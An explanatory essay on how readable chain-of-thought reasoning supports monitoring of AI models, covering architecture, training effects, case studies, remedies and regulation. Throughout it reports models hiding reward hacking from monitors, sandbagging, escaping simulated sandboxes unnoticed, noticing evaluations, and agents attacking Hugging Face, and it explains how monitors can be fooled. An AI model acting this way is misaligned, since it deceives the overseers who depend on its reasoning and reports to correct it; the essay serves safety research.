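Even clear written reasoning shows only the steps a model wrote down, and a capable model can leave many out. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, give two reasons why a model might write its steps down. It may need to because it can't do the task otherwise, or it may just tend to. A model that only tends to can stop after more training, or when it recognises that someone is reading. Monitoring is more reliable when the model needs to write its steps down, but that lasts only while the task is too hard for it to do internally. Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much of the success of monitoring so far depends on each.

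### Why models have to write out long tasks

Each layer of a network can use only results from the layers below it, so one pass through the network allows a fixed number of steps that each need the result of the one before. At the end of the pass, the network produces a token. To continue from that result, it has to write the token down and read it back in at the bottom layer.

Consider a treasure hunt in which each clue gives the location of the next. Nobody can find clue 100 without reading the other 99, however many people help. If a network can follow 10 clues in one pass, it needs at least ten passes to follow 100, and it has to write something down after each of the first nine. In general,

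times the model must write before answering ≥ (dependent steps ÷ steps per pass) − 1

Each layer in a later pass can also use activations from earlier passes, but only from lower layers, so this doesn't make the chain of steps longer. Information from a high layer can get back to a lower one only through a written token.

The limit applies to the number of steps that must happen in order, not to the total amount of work. Adding up 100 numbers takes 99 additions, but a network could add them in pairs, keep adding the results in pairs, and finish in seven rounds. A model might therefore immediately answer a question that takes many calculations, but still need to write out its reasoning to follow a treasure hunt in which each of 100 clues leads to the next.

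This argument shows that some of the information a model uses on a long task must appear in its text, but not that people can understand the text. Korbak and colleagues base their case for readability on the fact that models learn to write from human language. However, o3's odd vocabulary shows that this doesn't guarantee readable text.

The revealing part of the reasoning may also be short enough that the model doesn't need to write it down. An accountant who is embezzling money may need a notepad for the long sums, but not to remember the plan to steal. Korbak and colleagues accept that the written reasoning on a hard task could therefore look harmless.

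### Better layers and repeated layers

A network can get better at unwritten reasoning without adding layers. Someone who has memorised that 17 × 24 = 408 doesn't need to write out the multiplication. Similarly, a network that has learned more facts and better methods can do more useful work with the same number of layers.

Training to predict text probably encourages models to reason without writing the steps down. Writers often skip steps. For example, a textbook might give an equation and continue "so *x* = 12". The model must predict "12" without writing the missing steps, so it can lower its loss on that token only by doing them internally or by recognising the answer.

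Developers can also make the network deeper. One way to do so without adding weights is recurrent depth, which means running the same layers several times in one pass. Researchers call a network that does this a looped transformer. Suppose a network has 60 layers and runs 20 of them four times each. Each pass then goes through 120 layers instead of 60. If the network makes full use of the extra layers, it can follow 20 clues in one pass and needs to write only four times, instead of nine, to reach clue 100.

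Hashim (2026) points out in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that recurrent depth gets more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to use it, even though it leaves people with less of the model's reasoning to read.

Some experimental models reason in long sequences of activations rather than words, which researchers call "neuralese". Feeding a model's activations back into it a fixed number of times raises the limit on how much it can reason without writing. A model that could do this indefinitely would have no such limit, and Korbak and colleagues warn that it might not need to write down any of its reasoning.

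### OpenAI's study of the model lifecycle

In a November 2026 study, OpenAI examined how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models affect monitoring. It used two proxies for monitorability. The first, no-CoT capability, is how much a model can do without writing out a chain of thought, which determines how much it has to write. The second, controllability, is how well a model can follow instructions about what its chain of thought contains, such as an instruction to avoid a certain topic. A highly controllable model could, if it had a reason to, also leave out something a monitor is looking for.

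| Change during development | Effect |
|---|---|
| Lower perplexity after pretraining | Higher no-CoT capability |
| Some changes to the architecture | Higher no-CoT capability |
| Reinforcement learning | Can increase controllability |
| Training on model-generated text | Can increase controllability |

As pretraining improves, models need to write down less of their reasoning, and later training can give them more control over what they do write. OpenAI therefore expects monitoring through written reasoning to get harder as models scale.

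The result for reinforcement learning was a surprise, because eight months earlier OpenAI had found that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought. The Decoder reported that, in that study, reinforcement learning with checkable answers reduced this control by more than a factor of ten. Models also had less control on harder tasks or with longer reasoning, while larger open-weight models had more control than smaller ones.

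Both results can be right if the effect depends on what the training involves. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) suggests one reason for the change. Early reasoning models mostly solved self-contained problems, but newer ones also use tools and communicate with people and other AI systems while they reason. Developers have to supervise much of that communication, which makes it harder to separate the text they train directly from the reasoning they try to leave alone. A model that learns to be careful about its messages might therefore become careful about its reasoning too.

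### Perplexity and no-CoT capability

There is evidence besides OpenAI's study that better text prediction reduces the need for written reasoning. In December 2026, draganover compiled results from several developers' models and found a strong correlation between a base model's perplexity before any further training and the finished model's capability without written reasoning.

The analysis measures this capability by how long a person would need to do the hardest tasks that the model can do without visible reasoning. Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an AI-written satirical summary of the analysis, gives an estimate of 25 minutes (error bars 15 to 50) for an internal OpenAI model. If the trend continues, models will be able to do hour-long tasks this way in 2027, though the error bars are wide enough to move that date considerably.

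This capability is also hard for outsiders to measure, because they can't always turn off a model's reasoning. According to Barlark, the analysis left out any Claude model that reasoned on more than 10 percent of the samples. For the remaining Claude models, it marked an answer wrong whenever the model had reasoned first, so the estimates for them are, if anything, too low. A model that reasoned on 8 percent of the problems could score at most 92 percent, even if it could have solved all of them without reasoning.

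The analysis also includes a correlation across 25 open-weight models, but this can't fully separate the effect of lower perplexity from other causes. Models with lower perplexity are usually newer and larger, and their developers have often improved other parts of the training.

Models also improve for reasons other than lower perplexity. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity. Their scores on a combined index of benchmarks rose 52 percent as fast as those of the best open-weight models, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. If the best models gained 10 points in a year, models at a fixed perplexity would gain about 5.

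So perhaps half of the recent progress in open models came from elsewhere, mainly from training after the base model was finished. Some of that training teaches models to make better use of written reasoning, which gives people more to read. This is evidence that not every gain in capability makes reasoning less informative. However, Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to closed models. A developer could also hold perplexity constant and still increase no-CoT capability by changing the architecture.

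### GPT-6 Astra

The sharpest fall in monitorability so far came with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The system card, the safety report published with the model, describes tests in which OpenAI measured the share of misbehaviour that three kinds of monitor caught. One had access only to the chain of thought, another only to actions and outputs, and the third to everything.

The monitor that read only the chain of thought caught less with Astra than with earlier models. It still caught almost everything on some tests, but declined most on others, such as those involving destructive actions or health questions. Astra also used fewer reasoning tokens, which left less evidence to find. This fits with what OpenAI reported in 2025, that models that think for longer tend to be easier to monitor.

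Controllability, or how often a model follows instructions about the content of its chain of thought, rose to 60.9 percent in Astra, compared with 16.1 percent in GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent in GPT-5.5 Thinking. These figures are for chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long.

The UK AI Security Institute also tested Astra's no-CoT capability on maths problems before release. It estimated this capability at about 30 minutes, again measured by how long people need to solve the problems. The institute warned that its testing time had been limited and that contamination might have inflated the result.

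Contamination means that a model's training data included the test problems or very similar ones. This matters particularly here because recalling an answer takes far fewer steps than working one out. A model that had memorized the answers would seem to have done 30 minutes of reasoning internally when it had done almost none. Problems written after the model's training ended would give a more reliable estimate.

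The institute returned to the subject in December, when Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening faster than they had expected. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, by the Chinese news outlet ifeng Tech (2026), Astra could now solve problems without writing any working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No model tested earlier could do this with problems that would take the student more than about 6 minutes.

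A jump from 6 to 40 minutes doesn't mean that Astra can do seven times as many dependent steps. A student may spend most of the 40 minutes trying approaches that fail, even if the solution is short. A network that recognises the right approach immediately needs only the steps of the solution. These estimates are therefore useful for comparing models on one kind of problem, but they don't directly measure how long a harmful plan a model could work out without writing it down.

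### The dispute over the cause

OpenAI attributes the fall mainly to Astra's greater capability. Tomek Korbak, who investigated it at OpenAI, said the company did not think the architecture or direct training on the reasoning was responsible. He found that controllability had risen during Astra's reinforcement learning, which had not happened with previous models. He also found that controllability was strongly correlated with no-CoT capability across a few generations of models. But the two could have risen for separate reasons, so the correlation is only weak evidence that greater capability drives both.

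Others suspected recurrent depth, after The Information reported in September 2026 that Astra used it. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said that, if true, this might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Pachocki answered that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Hashim takes this to mean that Astra must still write down much of its reasoning. By the earlier formula, doubling the depth would roughly halve how often a model has to write on a given task. That would make monitoring significantly harder, but it would be far from replacing written reasoning with neuralese. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the comparison doesn't show how much deeper Astra is than the model before it.

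If better pretraining explains Astra's no-CoT capability, then Astra should fall on the same line as earlier models on a plot of this capability against perplexity. It seems to on OpenAI's plot, but OpenAI included Astra when fitting the line, which would pull the line towards Astra if it were an outlier.

Suppose three models, evenly spaced in perplexity, can do tasks of 1, 2 and 3 minutes, and a fourth model, one step further along, can do tasks of 10 minutes. A line through the first three predicts 4 minutes for the fourth, so it is 6 minutes above the trend. A line fitted to all four predicts 8.2 minutes, which shrinks the gap to 1.8 minutes.

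draganover therefore fitted the line again without Astra. By Barlark's account, Astra was then about 6.6 standard deviations above it on one benchmark, and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra was about 8 above it on another. Numbers this large depend on how closely a limited set of earlier models happened to follow the line, so we shouldn't read them as exact odds. Contaminated problems could also lift a model above the line, though they would have to affect both benchmarks. Still, lower perplexity alone probably doesn't explain what Astra can do without writing.

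That doesn't show that recurrent depth explains the rest. OpenAI may have changed its training data or methods in other ways that increased no-CoT capability. Other possible causes of the rise in controllability include model-generated text, accidental training pressure on the reasoning, and the growing number of web pages about AI companies reading chains of thought.

OpenAI could separate some of these causes by training two models to the same perplexity, one with loops and one without, and comparing what they can do without writing their reasoning down. A little evidence also comes from Google DeepMind, which has acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its earlier models, according to ifeng Tech. If Gemini 4 Argon has no recurrent depth, its lower monitorability would support OpenAI's explanation, or would suggest that both companies have adopted some other practice that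 reduces monitorability.

Pachocki has written that the ability to rely on this kind of monitoring is "progressively diminishing". If greater capability is the main cause, removing the loops from future models will do little to restore that ability.

### What monitors can still catch

Astra still had to write down its reasoning on hard tasks. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model had to solve unrelated maths problems during other tasks without being detected by a monitor. It solved the problems, but a monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions detected the extra maths every time. OpenAI concluded that Astra probably can't hide reasoning it needs to write. However, the monitor was looking specifically for irrelevant maths, which is easier than looking for any kind of misconduct.

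Taylor and colleagues found a similar limit on controllability. When told to leave something out of their reasoning, recent models succeeded more often than earlier ones, but they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. The tests used explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models leave things out in ordinary use.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Greenblatt, who helped investigate, said the team had relied heavily on the agents' written chains of thought to work out what had happened.

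People can also watch what a model does. Even a model that reasons internally has to act to delete a file or send a message. In OpenAI's tests, the monitor given only the model's actions did better with Astra than with earlier models. The monitors OpenAI uses in practice are given both actions and reasoning, and Korbak said these still worked reliably.

Taylor and colleagues got less reassuring results from a monitor that was given only the models' actions. They asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off got out without raising an alarm in 45 percent of its attempts. Earlier models did so in less than 15 percent of theirs. These percentages exclude runs in which a model refused to try. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64 percent of its runs overall.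 If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it got out unnoticed in about 16 percent of the runs there.

The monitor caught almost every escape that needed the most complex actions. As with written reasoning, misbehaviour seems hardest to hide when it takes many steps.

These tests may not predict how models behave elsewhere, because models often notice that they are being tested. In 96 percent of runs in a test before its release, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. OpenAI also found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was reading it. Monitoring that relies on models' tendency to write out their reasoning may therefore fail when a model has something to hide.

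A model's reasoning and actions may not be enough to detect sandbagging, which means doing worse on a test on purpose. A wrong answer looks the same whether the model made a mistake or chose to fail, and choosing to fail takes little reasoning. OpenAI's system card says the company probably could not reliably catch Astra if it tried to sandbag covertly.

The protection people get from reading a model's written reasoning therefore depends on whether the most serious harms require long reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think many do, especially those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, such as a model secretly copying its weights to another computer. But a model needs less reasoning to cause harm when people have already given it the necessary access. An agent that pays a company's invoices could send a large sum to the wrong account in one step, with nothing in its chain of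 thought to explain why.

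## Ways to keep reasoning readable and what they cost

As models get better at working without writing out their reasoning, developers can't keep all of that reasoning visible. Developers can still influence how much a model writes down and how well the text matches what the model does. Some methods take a few weeks of staff time, while others need more computation every time the model runs.

### Leaving the reasoning ungraded

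When a monitor catches a model planning to cheat, developers can penalise the plan, but the model can then avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by cheating without writing about it. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, reported that agents found more complex and harder-to-detect ways to cheat as reinforcement learning increased, which makes penalising the plan more tempting.

Suppose a coding model earns 1 point for passing the tests and loses 1 point if a monitor sees cheating in its reasoning. If it can solve a problem properly 20 percent of the time, honest work earns 0.2 points on average. Cheating earns 0 points if the reasoning reveals it and 1 point if it doesn't. Once the model happens to cheat without revealing it, training will make it do so more often.

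Rewarding tidy reasoning can have a similar effect. A grader that prefers clean, confident text will penalize false starts, doubts and mentions of shortcuts, which are often the parts most useful to a monitor. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the blogger thezvi therefore wants developers to train only on the final output, and never on the signal they use to detect misbehavior.

Google measured the effect of grading a model's reasoning in a small training run that was not part of any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The share of reward hacks (ways of earning reward without doing the task as intended) that the model's reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2 percent at the start of the run to 36.4 percent at the end. Signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26 percent, but words related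 to hacking became 61 percent rarer, so anyone counting those words would have thought that hacking had fallen by more than half. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the grading probably caused the change.

OpenAI has produced the same kind of damage on purpose. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues rewarded a model for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. Its chains of thought became much shorter, and some eventually shrank to a single filler word such as "Weasel". In another run, they penalised a model for mentioning three topics, including reward hacking. Monitorability fell in only one of their 13 evaluations, perhaps because those topics rarely came up in training.

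This second result makes accidental grading hard to assess. OpenAI discovered that some of its language-model graders could read the reasoning of recent models during training. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, this affected 1.5 percent of attempts. OpenAI found no clear harm. Seeing the reasoning made no easily measured difference to the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected stages.

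Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI. The reviewer, from an AI safety organisation, thought the evidence removed about 80 percent of the extra concern about deploying these models. The rest comes from the size of the training run. Graders with slightly different prompts might disagree 3 percent of the time anyway, so OpenAI's comparison could miss a 1 percent effect. If the run had ten trillion tokens, which is the reviewer's guess, the pressure on the reasoning could be equivalent to fully grading

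10 trillion × 1.5% × 1% = 1.5 billion tokens

That may be more than in almost any published experiment on how quickly reinforcement learning damages monitorability.

An average monitorability score could also miss the most important change. Suppose a grader saw the model's reasoning in 15,000 of a million attempts and marked down the 15 in which the model mentioned wanting power. The model might learn to leave out such statements while the rest of its reasoning, and its average score, stayed the same. Redwood Research estimates about a 3 percent chance that grading suppressed something of this kind. It expects that the reasoning would still reveal most harmful actions, but people would lose early evidence that the model had bad goals.

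Keeping graders away from the reasoning takes little work. Anthropic accidentally let graders see it in about 8 percent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and the same error affected two earlier models. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* estimates that noticing the error would have taken a few hours, and building a process to prevent such errors would have taken a couple of person-weeks. A check of 100 random episodes would have had only about a 1 in 4,000 chance (0.92^100) of missing an error that affected 8 percent of episodes. The same check would almost certainly have missed another of Anthropic's errors, which affected fewer than 1 in 10,000 episodes. An automatic test could change only the reasoning in many episodes and check whether the reward changes.

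Reasoning can become less informative even if no grader reads it. Developers train new models partly on text from older ones, and that text may already leave things out. Rewards for good answers can also change how a model reasons. Redwood Research therefore warns activists and companies against focusing too much on the one mistake of letting graders read the reasoning.

### Using a smaller model that reasons for longer

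Longer chains of thought tend to be easier to monitor. Guan and colleagues found that monitorability rose and fell largely with the number of reasoning tokens during two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs. A company could therefore replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer.

Generating a token takes roughly two operations per weight. Here is how the costs might compare for two imaginary models that are equally good at a task:

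| | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 100 billion | 20 billion |
| Tokens written | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Operations | 200 trillion | 400 trillion |

The small model takes twice as much computation per answer, although it would have been cheaper to train. OpenAI calls the drawbacks of such a switch a "monitorability tax", and says they can also include a small loss of capability.

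Switching to a smaller model works only if that model can do the job. No smaller model can replace the most capable one at its highest reasoning setting, and that is also the model people have most reason to monitor. For easier work, which is most of what companies use AI for, they can switch now without any new research.

Developers can also spend the extra computation on monitoring. Guan and colleagues found that a weak monitor often did better when it reasoned for longer, especially if it could read the chain of thought. Asking the model follow-up questions, and showing the monitor the model's reasoning about them, helped substantially in many tests. A company could do this only in suspicious cases, which would take much less computation than making every answer longer. But a model that was hiding something might mislead the monitor again.

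### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the answer

Extra length helps only if the extra text is informative. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, propose rewarding the information directly. Their measure is mutual information, which here means how much the reasoning helps to predict the output beyond what the prompt already indicates. They estimate it as follows:

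1. The model attempts the same problem 16 times, writing a chain of thought and an answer each time.
2. For each answer, the training program calculates how likely the model was to give it after its own chain of thought.
3. The program calculates how likely the model would be to give that answer after each of the 16 chains, and averages the results.
4. It compares the two figures:

information = ln(probability after its own chain ÷ average probability after all the chains)

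The program then divides this by the length of the answer and turns it into a reward.

Suppose, for example, that there are only four attempts. An answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain, and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the others. The average is 0.3, so the information is ln(0.8 ÷ 0.3), or 0.98. If all four chains contained the same vague plan, the answer might have a probability of 0.8 after each of them, and the information would be ln(0.8 ÷ 0.8), or 0.

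A coding model might solve a problem properly in some attempts and hard-code the expected test results in others. If every attempt begins with "I'll write a general solution", the reasoning doesn't help anyone tell them apart. The model gets a higher reward if its reasoning indicates which approach it will take. This reward doesn't require developers to specify what cheating looks like, and it doesn't depend on a particular monitor that the model could learn to fool.

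Anwar and colleagues tested this mainly on small models in three settings where cheating was rewarded. In coding, the reward depended on two visible tests but not on a hidden third. In maths, any negative number counted as correct. In the third setting, models translated theorems into the proof-checking language Lean, and a trivial statement that compiled earned full marks.

In maths and Lean, the monitor became much less accurate even when nothing graded the reasoning. The models wrote what looked like genuine working, then gave an answer that exploited the flaw. This is strong evidence that leaving the reasoning ungraded is not enough to keep the monitor accurate. Rewarding the model for convincing the monitor made things worse. In coding, the model cheated less for about 400 steps, then learned to fool the monitor and went back to cheating.

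With the information reward added, the coding model stopped cheating and the maths model never started. In Lean, cheating fell but did not disappear. Another model rated how fully the finished models' reasoning explained their answers, on a scale from 0 to 4:

| Training reward | Coding | Maths | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Task and convincing the monitor | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
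| Task, convincing the monitor and information | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

Legibility ratings were between 3.9 and 4 in every case, so the cheating models' reasoning was very easy to read. A developer who looked only at clarity would have seen nothing wrong. The maths model's reasoning also seemed fairly complete while the model was learning to fool the monitor, so even a high completeness score doesn't prove that the reasoning is honest.

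More information doesn't guarantee better monitoring. The reasoning could help predict which variable names a program will use without indicating whether it will cheat. Anwar and colleagues prove that reading the reasoning can raise an ideal monitor's accuracy by at most

√(2 × information about the property being monitored)

If the reasoning carries 0.02 units of information about cheating, a monitor can gain at most 20 percentage points from reading it. A real monitor may gain less, particularly if the model doesn't use words in their ordinary sense.

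The effect on performance is unclear. On science questions, a larger model trained only for information got 81.6 percent right, compared with 91.4 percent for one trained only for correct answers. But the two scored about the same (90.0 and 89.8 percent) when the prompt explained the information reward and how to exploit it. Because the gap depends so much on the prompt, it could be an accident of one training run.

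Those prompts also tested whether the model would exploit the reward by copying its answer into its reasoning. When a different prompt told the model only that the evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable, 55 percent of chains contained at least two copies of the answer, up from 4 percent. Another model classified only about 1 percent of attempts as deliberate gaming, but the large rise suggests that the prompt encouraged copying.

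A follow-up study, *Monitorability Is Trainable*, found that removing the copied answers hardly affected monitorability. It applied the information reward in a separate stage after ordinary training. To discourage private codes, the researchers also penalised the model if the answers it gave after a particular chain of thought changed too much.

In one experiment, researchers first trained a model to reason more briefly, which lowered its monitorability on science questions from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The extra stage then recovered 56 percent of this loss and kept 80 percent of the saving in tokens. On competition maths, it recovered only 24 percent of the loss and kept about 72 percent of the saving. A simple reward for longer reasoning was competitive here, so developers may not need the more complicated method to undo this kind of compression.

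The information reward had a clearer advantage with a coding model that had learned to hide its cheating:

| | Before | Information reward | Length reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that cheat | 86.3% | 26.6% | 64.4% |
| Cheating the monitor catches | 1.4% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| False alarms | 2.9% | 3.9% | 3.0% |

With the information reward, undetected cheating fell from about 85 percent to about 17 percent of all attempts. Most of this drop came from the model cheating less, since the monitor still missed more than 60 percent of the remaining cheating.

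The researchers don't yet know whether these gains would survive further training or a model's attempts to evade monitoring. The method would also need more computation for agents, because the program would have to generate and score alternative versions of long tasks. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) tested three other training methods, including one with rewards based on a monitor. All three could improve monitorability, but the paper's two scores sometimes led to different conclusions about the same task.

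### Improving the prompt instead of the weights

Developers can also improve a model's performance without changing its weights. In prompt optimisation, a second language model edits the instructions given to the first, tests the new version and keeps changes that earn more reward. Everything the system learns this way is in the prompt, where people can read it.

Researchers compared one such method, GEPA, with reinforcement learning in three settings with deliberately flawed rewards. In one, some simulated users trusted AI advice and others were sceptical. The reward favoured agreeing with the trusting users' false beliefs and correcting the sceptical users. The prompt GEPA produced described this strategy explicitly and included instructions to check the user's history and then confirm or debunk the belief. Models trained with reinforcement learning rarely mentioned in their reasoning that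 they were treating the two groups differently.

In all three settings, prompts that caused frequent cheating usually described the cheating. They did so more consistently than the reasoning of models that cheated as often after reinforcement learning. However, the researchers had chosen settings where a model could cheat without writing any reasoning, which favoured the prompts in this comparison. When they deleted the instructions to cheat from the prompts, the models generally cheated less and did better at the real task.

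A prompt is much easier to inspect than a model's reasoning, because a developer can read one prompt instead of millions of chains of thought. But in two of the three settings, no prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did. Showing the model that edits the prompt examples from a model trained with reinforcement learning closed part of the gap. A prompt also doesn't show what a model already does without it. If the model cheats from the start, the prompt doesn't need an instruction to cheat.

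Prompts can become unreadable too, since some other optimisation methods produce strings of random-looking tokens that change a model's behaviour. For now, prompt optimisation seems more useful for finding flaws in a reward before expensive training begins than for replacing that training.

### Who pays

When a company pays to keep its models' reasoning readable, some of the benefit goes to other people. If its agent costs twice as much to run, customers see the higher price immediately, but they may never hear about the accidents that monitoring prevented. A rival could sell an equally capable agent for less by letting it reason internally. Each company might therefore be unwilling to pay for monitoring alone, even if it would prefer that they all paid.

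Competition explains why companies choose short reasoning or recurrent depth better than it explains accidental grading. Two weeks of staff time is a trivial expense for Anthropic. Redwood Research notes that the company didn't rely much on written reasoning in its risk report, so protecting that reasoning was not a top priority. Companies also have selfish reasons to keep reasoning readable, because it helps them find faults in their training and investigate incidents.

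OpenAI has made some public commitments. Guan and colleagues say the company does not directly reward the style or content of the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (April 2026), Guan, Wang and colleagues called monitorability an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy and released most of the company's test data so that others could run the same tests. OpenAI could keep these commitments and still release models that are harder to monitor, as it did with GPT-6 Astra, because better pretraining also reduces how much a model needs to write.

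Every developer could also, with little effort, publish what each new model can do without a chain of thought, which outsiders often can't measure, and how well it can control what appears in one. A change can go unnoticed if nobody tests for it. Vincent Cheng points out that, as of October 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had stronger control over its reasoning than any other model, but nobody knew this when it was released because the relevant benchmark didn't exist yet.

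Publishing these results might give competitors some information about a company's training, but much less than full details would. Commercial secrecy already limits outside reviews. For example, OpenAI's report on accidental grading left out the total amount of reinforcement learning, which Redwood Research considers the most important missing fact.

### Legal duties

A law could put the same burden on all developers in a market. In *Suspicious Minds*, Winter and O'Keefe (2026) argue that AI that can't be monitored undermines accountability, and that AI must not become more capable by becoming harder to scrutinize. They begin with incidents from 2026, including an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face and a false tip that Anthropic's agents sent to a real police department.

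Readable reasoning matters to accountability because legal responsibility often depends on why something happened. If an agent breaks into another company's computers, a court might want to know whether it mistook them for part of a test or knew they were real and went ahead anyway. Its actions could be identical in both cases, but its reasoning might show which one happened. The answer could also affect whether the developer should have foreseen the problem.

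American laws do little to preserve an AI agent's reasoning as evidence. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, notes that state laws require developers to report safety incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. A developer could delete the agent's reasoning and still report the incident on time. Requiring developers to keep the reasoning would mainly require storage and sacrifice some privacy, though it wouldn't help if the model had written nothing useful.

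The European Union's AI Act has a broader transparency duty. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, must make them transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output and use it appropriately, but the Act doesn't require a model to write down its reasoning. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws.

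In *Regulation of Language Models With Interpretability Will Likely Result In A Performance Trade-Off*, Kenny and Shah (2024) tried to measure how much such duties might reduce performance. They built a language model that had to classify text using human-defined features, much as Steerling-8B uses labelled concepts. Its classification performance fell by about 7 percent. People who worked with it were still faster than people with no AI help, and their confidence was better justified. That comparison suggests that a regulated model can still be useful, but not that it is as useful as an unrestricted one. The 7 percent drop also comes from one design on one kind of task, so regulators can't use it to estimate how much readable reasoning would reduce performance in general.

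### The case against binding rules

AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute wants to develop best practice with companies and others, and is not seeking to mandate requirements. This work could later inform formal standards. The drawback of waiting is that the evidence people rely on may disappear first, given the decline in monitorability reported by Taylor and colleagues at the same institute.

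One reason to wait before regulating is that a simple rule could forbid a good remedy. A ban on training the chain of thought would stop developers from penalising suspicious reasoning, but it would also forbid the information reward and DeepSeek's reward for staying in one language. Regulators would need to distinguish rewarding a model for appearing harmless from rewarding it for being informative, and researchers are still working out how to do that reliably.

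A minimum monitorability score would give companies a strong reason to train for the test, and a model might learn to write reasoning that passes it while leaving out other things. The score also depends on which monitor reads the reasoning, so a company could pass by choosing a better monitor without changing its model.

Readable reasoning is also unnecessary for some work. If a computer can check every step of a finished proof, people can trust the result without knowing how the model found it. A general rule requiring readable reasoning would make models reason at greater length on this work too, and developers outside the regulator's reach wouldn't have to follow it.

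These objections are weaker against duties to keep records and disclose facts. A developer could be required to store the model's reasoning behind serious incidents and to report whether any grader could read the chain of thought during training, while remaining free to choose its training methods. Such duties would be a small burden, but they wouldn't stop a company from building a model that writes down little of its reasoning.

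## When the answer itself is hard for people to follow

If people can check an answer themselves, it matters less how much of the model's reasoning they can read. But training for correct results can also make the answers harder to follow, and the best answers may depend on ideas people have never learned.

### Solutions that people can check

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI studied this problem using school maths questions. They first trained a model only to reach the right answer. It began solving each question in several ways, which made its solutions longer. The solutions eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right.

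The researchers gave people 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. People could reliably judge solutions from before the training. With later solutions they were slower and made more mistakes, especially on questions the model often got wrong, where checking matters most. The time limit probably exaggerates the effect, since a long solution is hard to judge in 45 seconds even if every line is clear.

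Kirchner and colleagues wanted a checker to accept the model's correct solutions and reject wrong ones, including wrong ones written to fool it. They therefore trained two models against each other. A prover writes solutions, and a much smaller verifier scores how likely each one is to be correct. The prover has two roles. In its helpful role, it should write correct solutions that score well. In its sneaky role, it should write wrong solutions that score well. Training goes in rounds:

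1. The verifier trains on correct and incorrect solutions, including those from earlier rounds, and learns to score the correct ones higher.
2. The prover trains in both roles against this verifier.
3. The researchers add the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training data, and the next round begins with fresh copies of both models.

The prover's reward depends on how a solution's score compares with the average for the same question. If the average is 2 and a solution scores 3.5, the prover gains 1.5 points if the solution suits its role and loses 1.5 if it doesn't. The prover loses 1 point for any solution that scores at or below the average, even a correct one. A helpful prover can therefore lose more for a correct solution that scores badly than for a wrong one that scores slightly above average. This reward may have made the model somewhat less accurate, but a version that put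 correctness first worked less well in training.

The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtle. In one problem, two flatmates had to split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, using paint that cost $50 a gallon and covered 400 square feet per gallon. The sneaky prover set out every step properly but gave 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. It therefore rounded up to four gallons instead of three, and its answer was $100 per flatmate instead of $75.

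In the main experiment, 75 people made about 16,000 judgements. They judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as the rounds went on. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as those from before training, and many more of them were correct. The verifier was only a thousandth of the prover's size, so training against a small model can make text easier for people to check. But a verifier ten times smaller made the training unstable, and one as large as the prover never became harder to fool.

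The helpful prover was still less accurate than the model trained only for correctness. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the accuracies at about 60 and 80 percent. This gap is the legibility tax, the performance given up to make a model's output easier to check. Kirchner and colleagues suspect their experiment overstates this tax, because the prover had to work out the answer in the same text that people would read.

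They also report that people became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes over the rounds. That evidence is weaker because it comes from a pilot study with ten people. The participants saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness could have affected their scores.

### A separate translator

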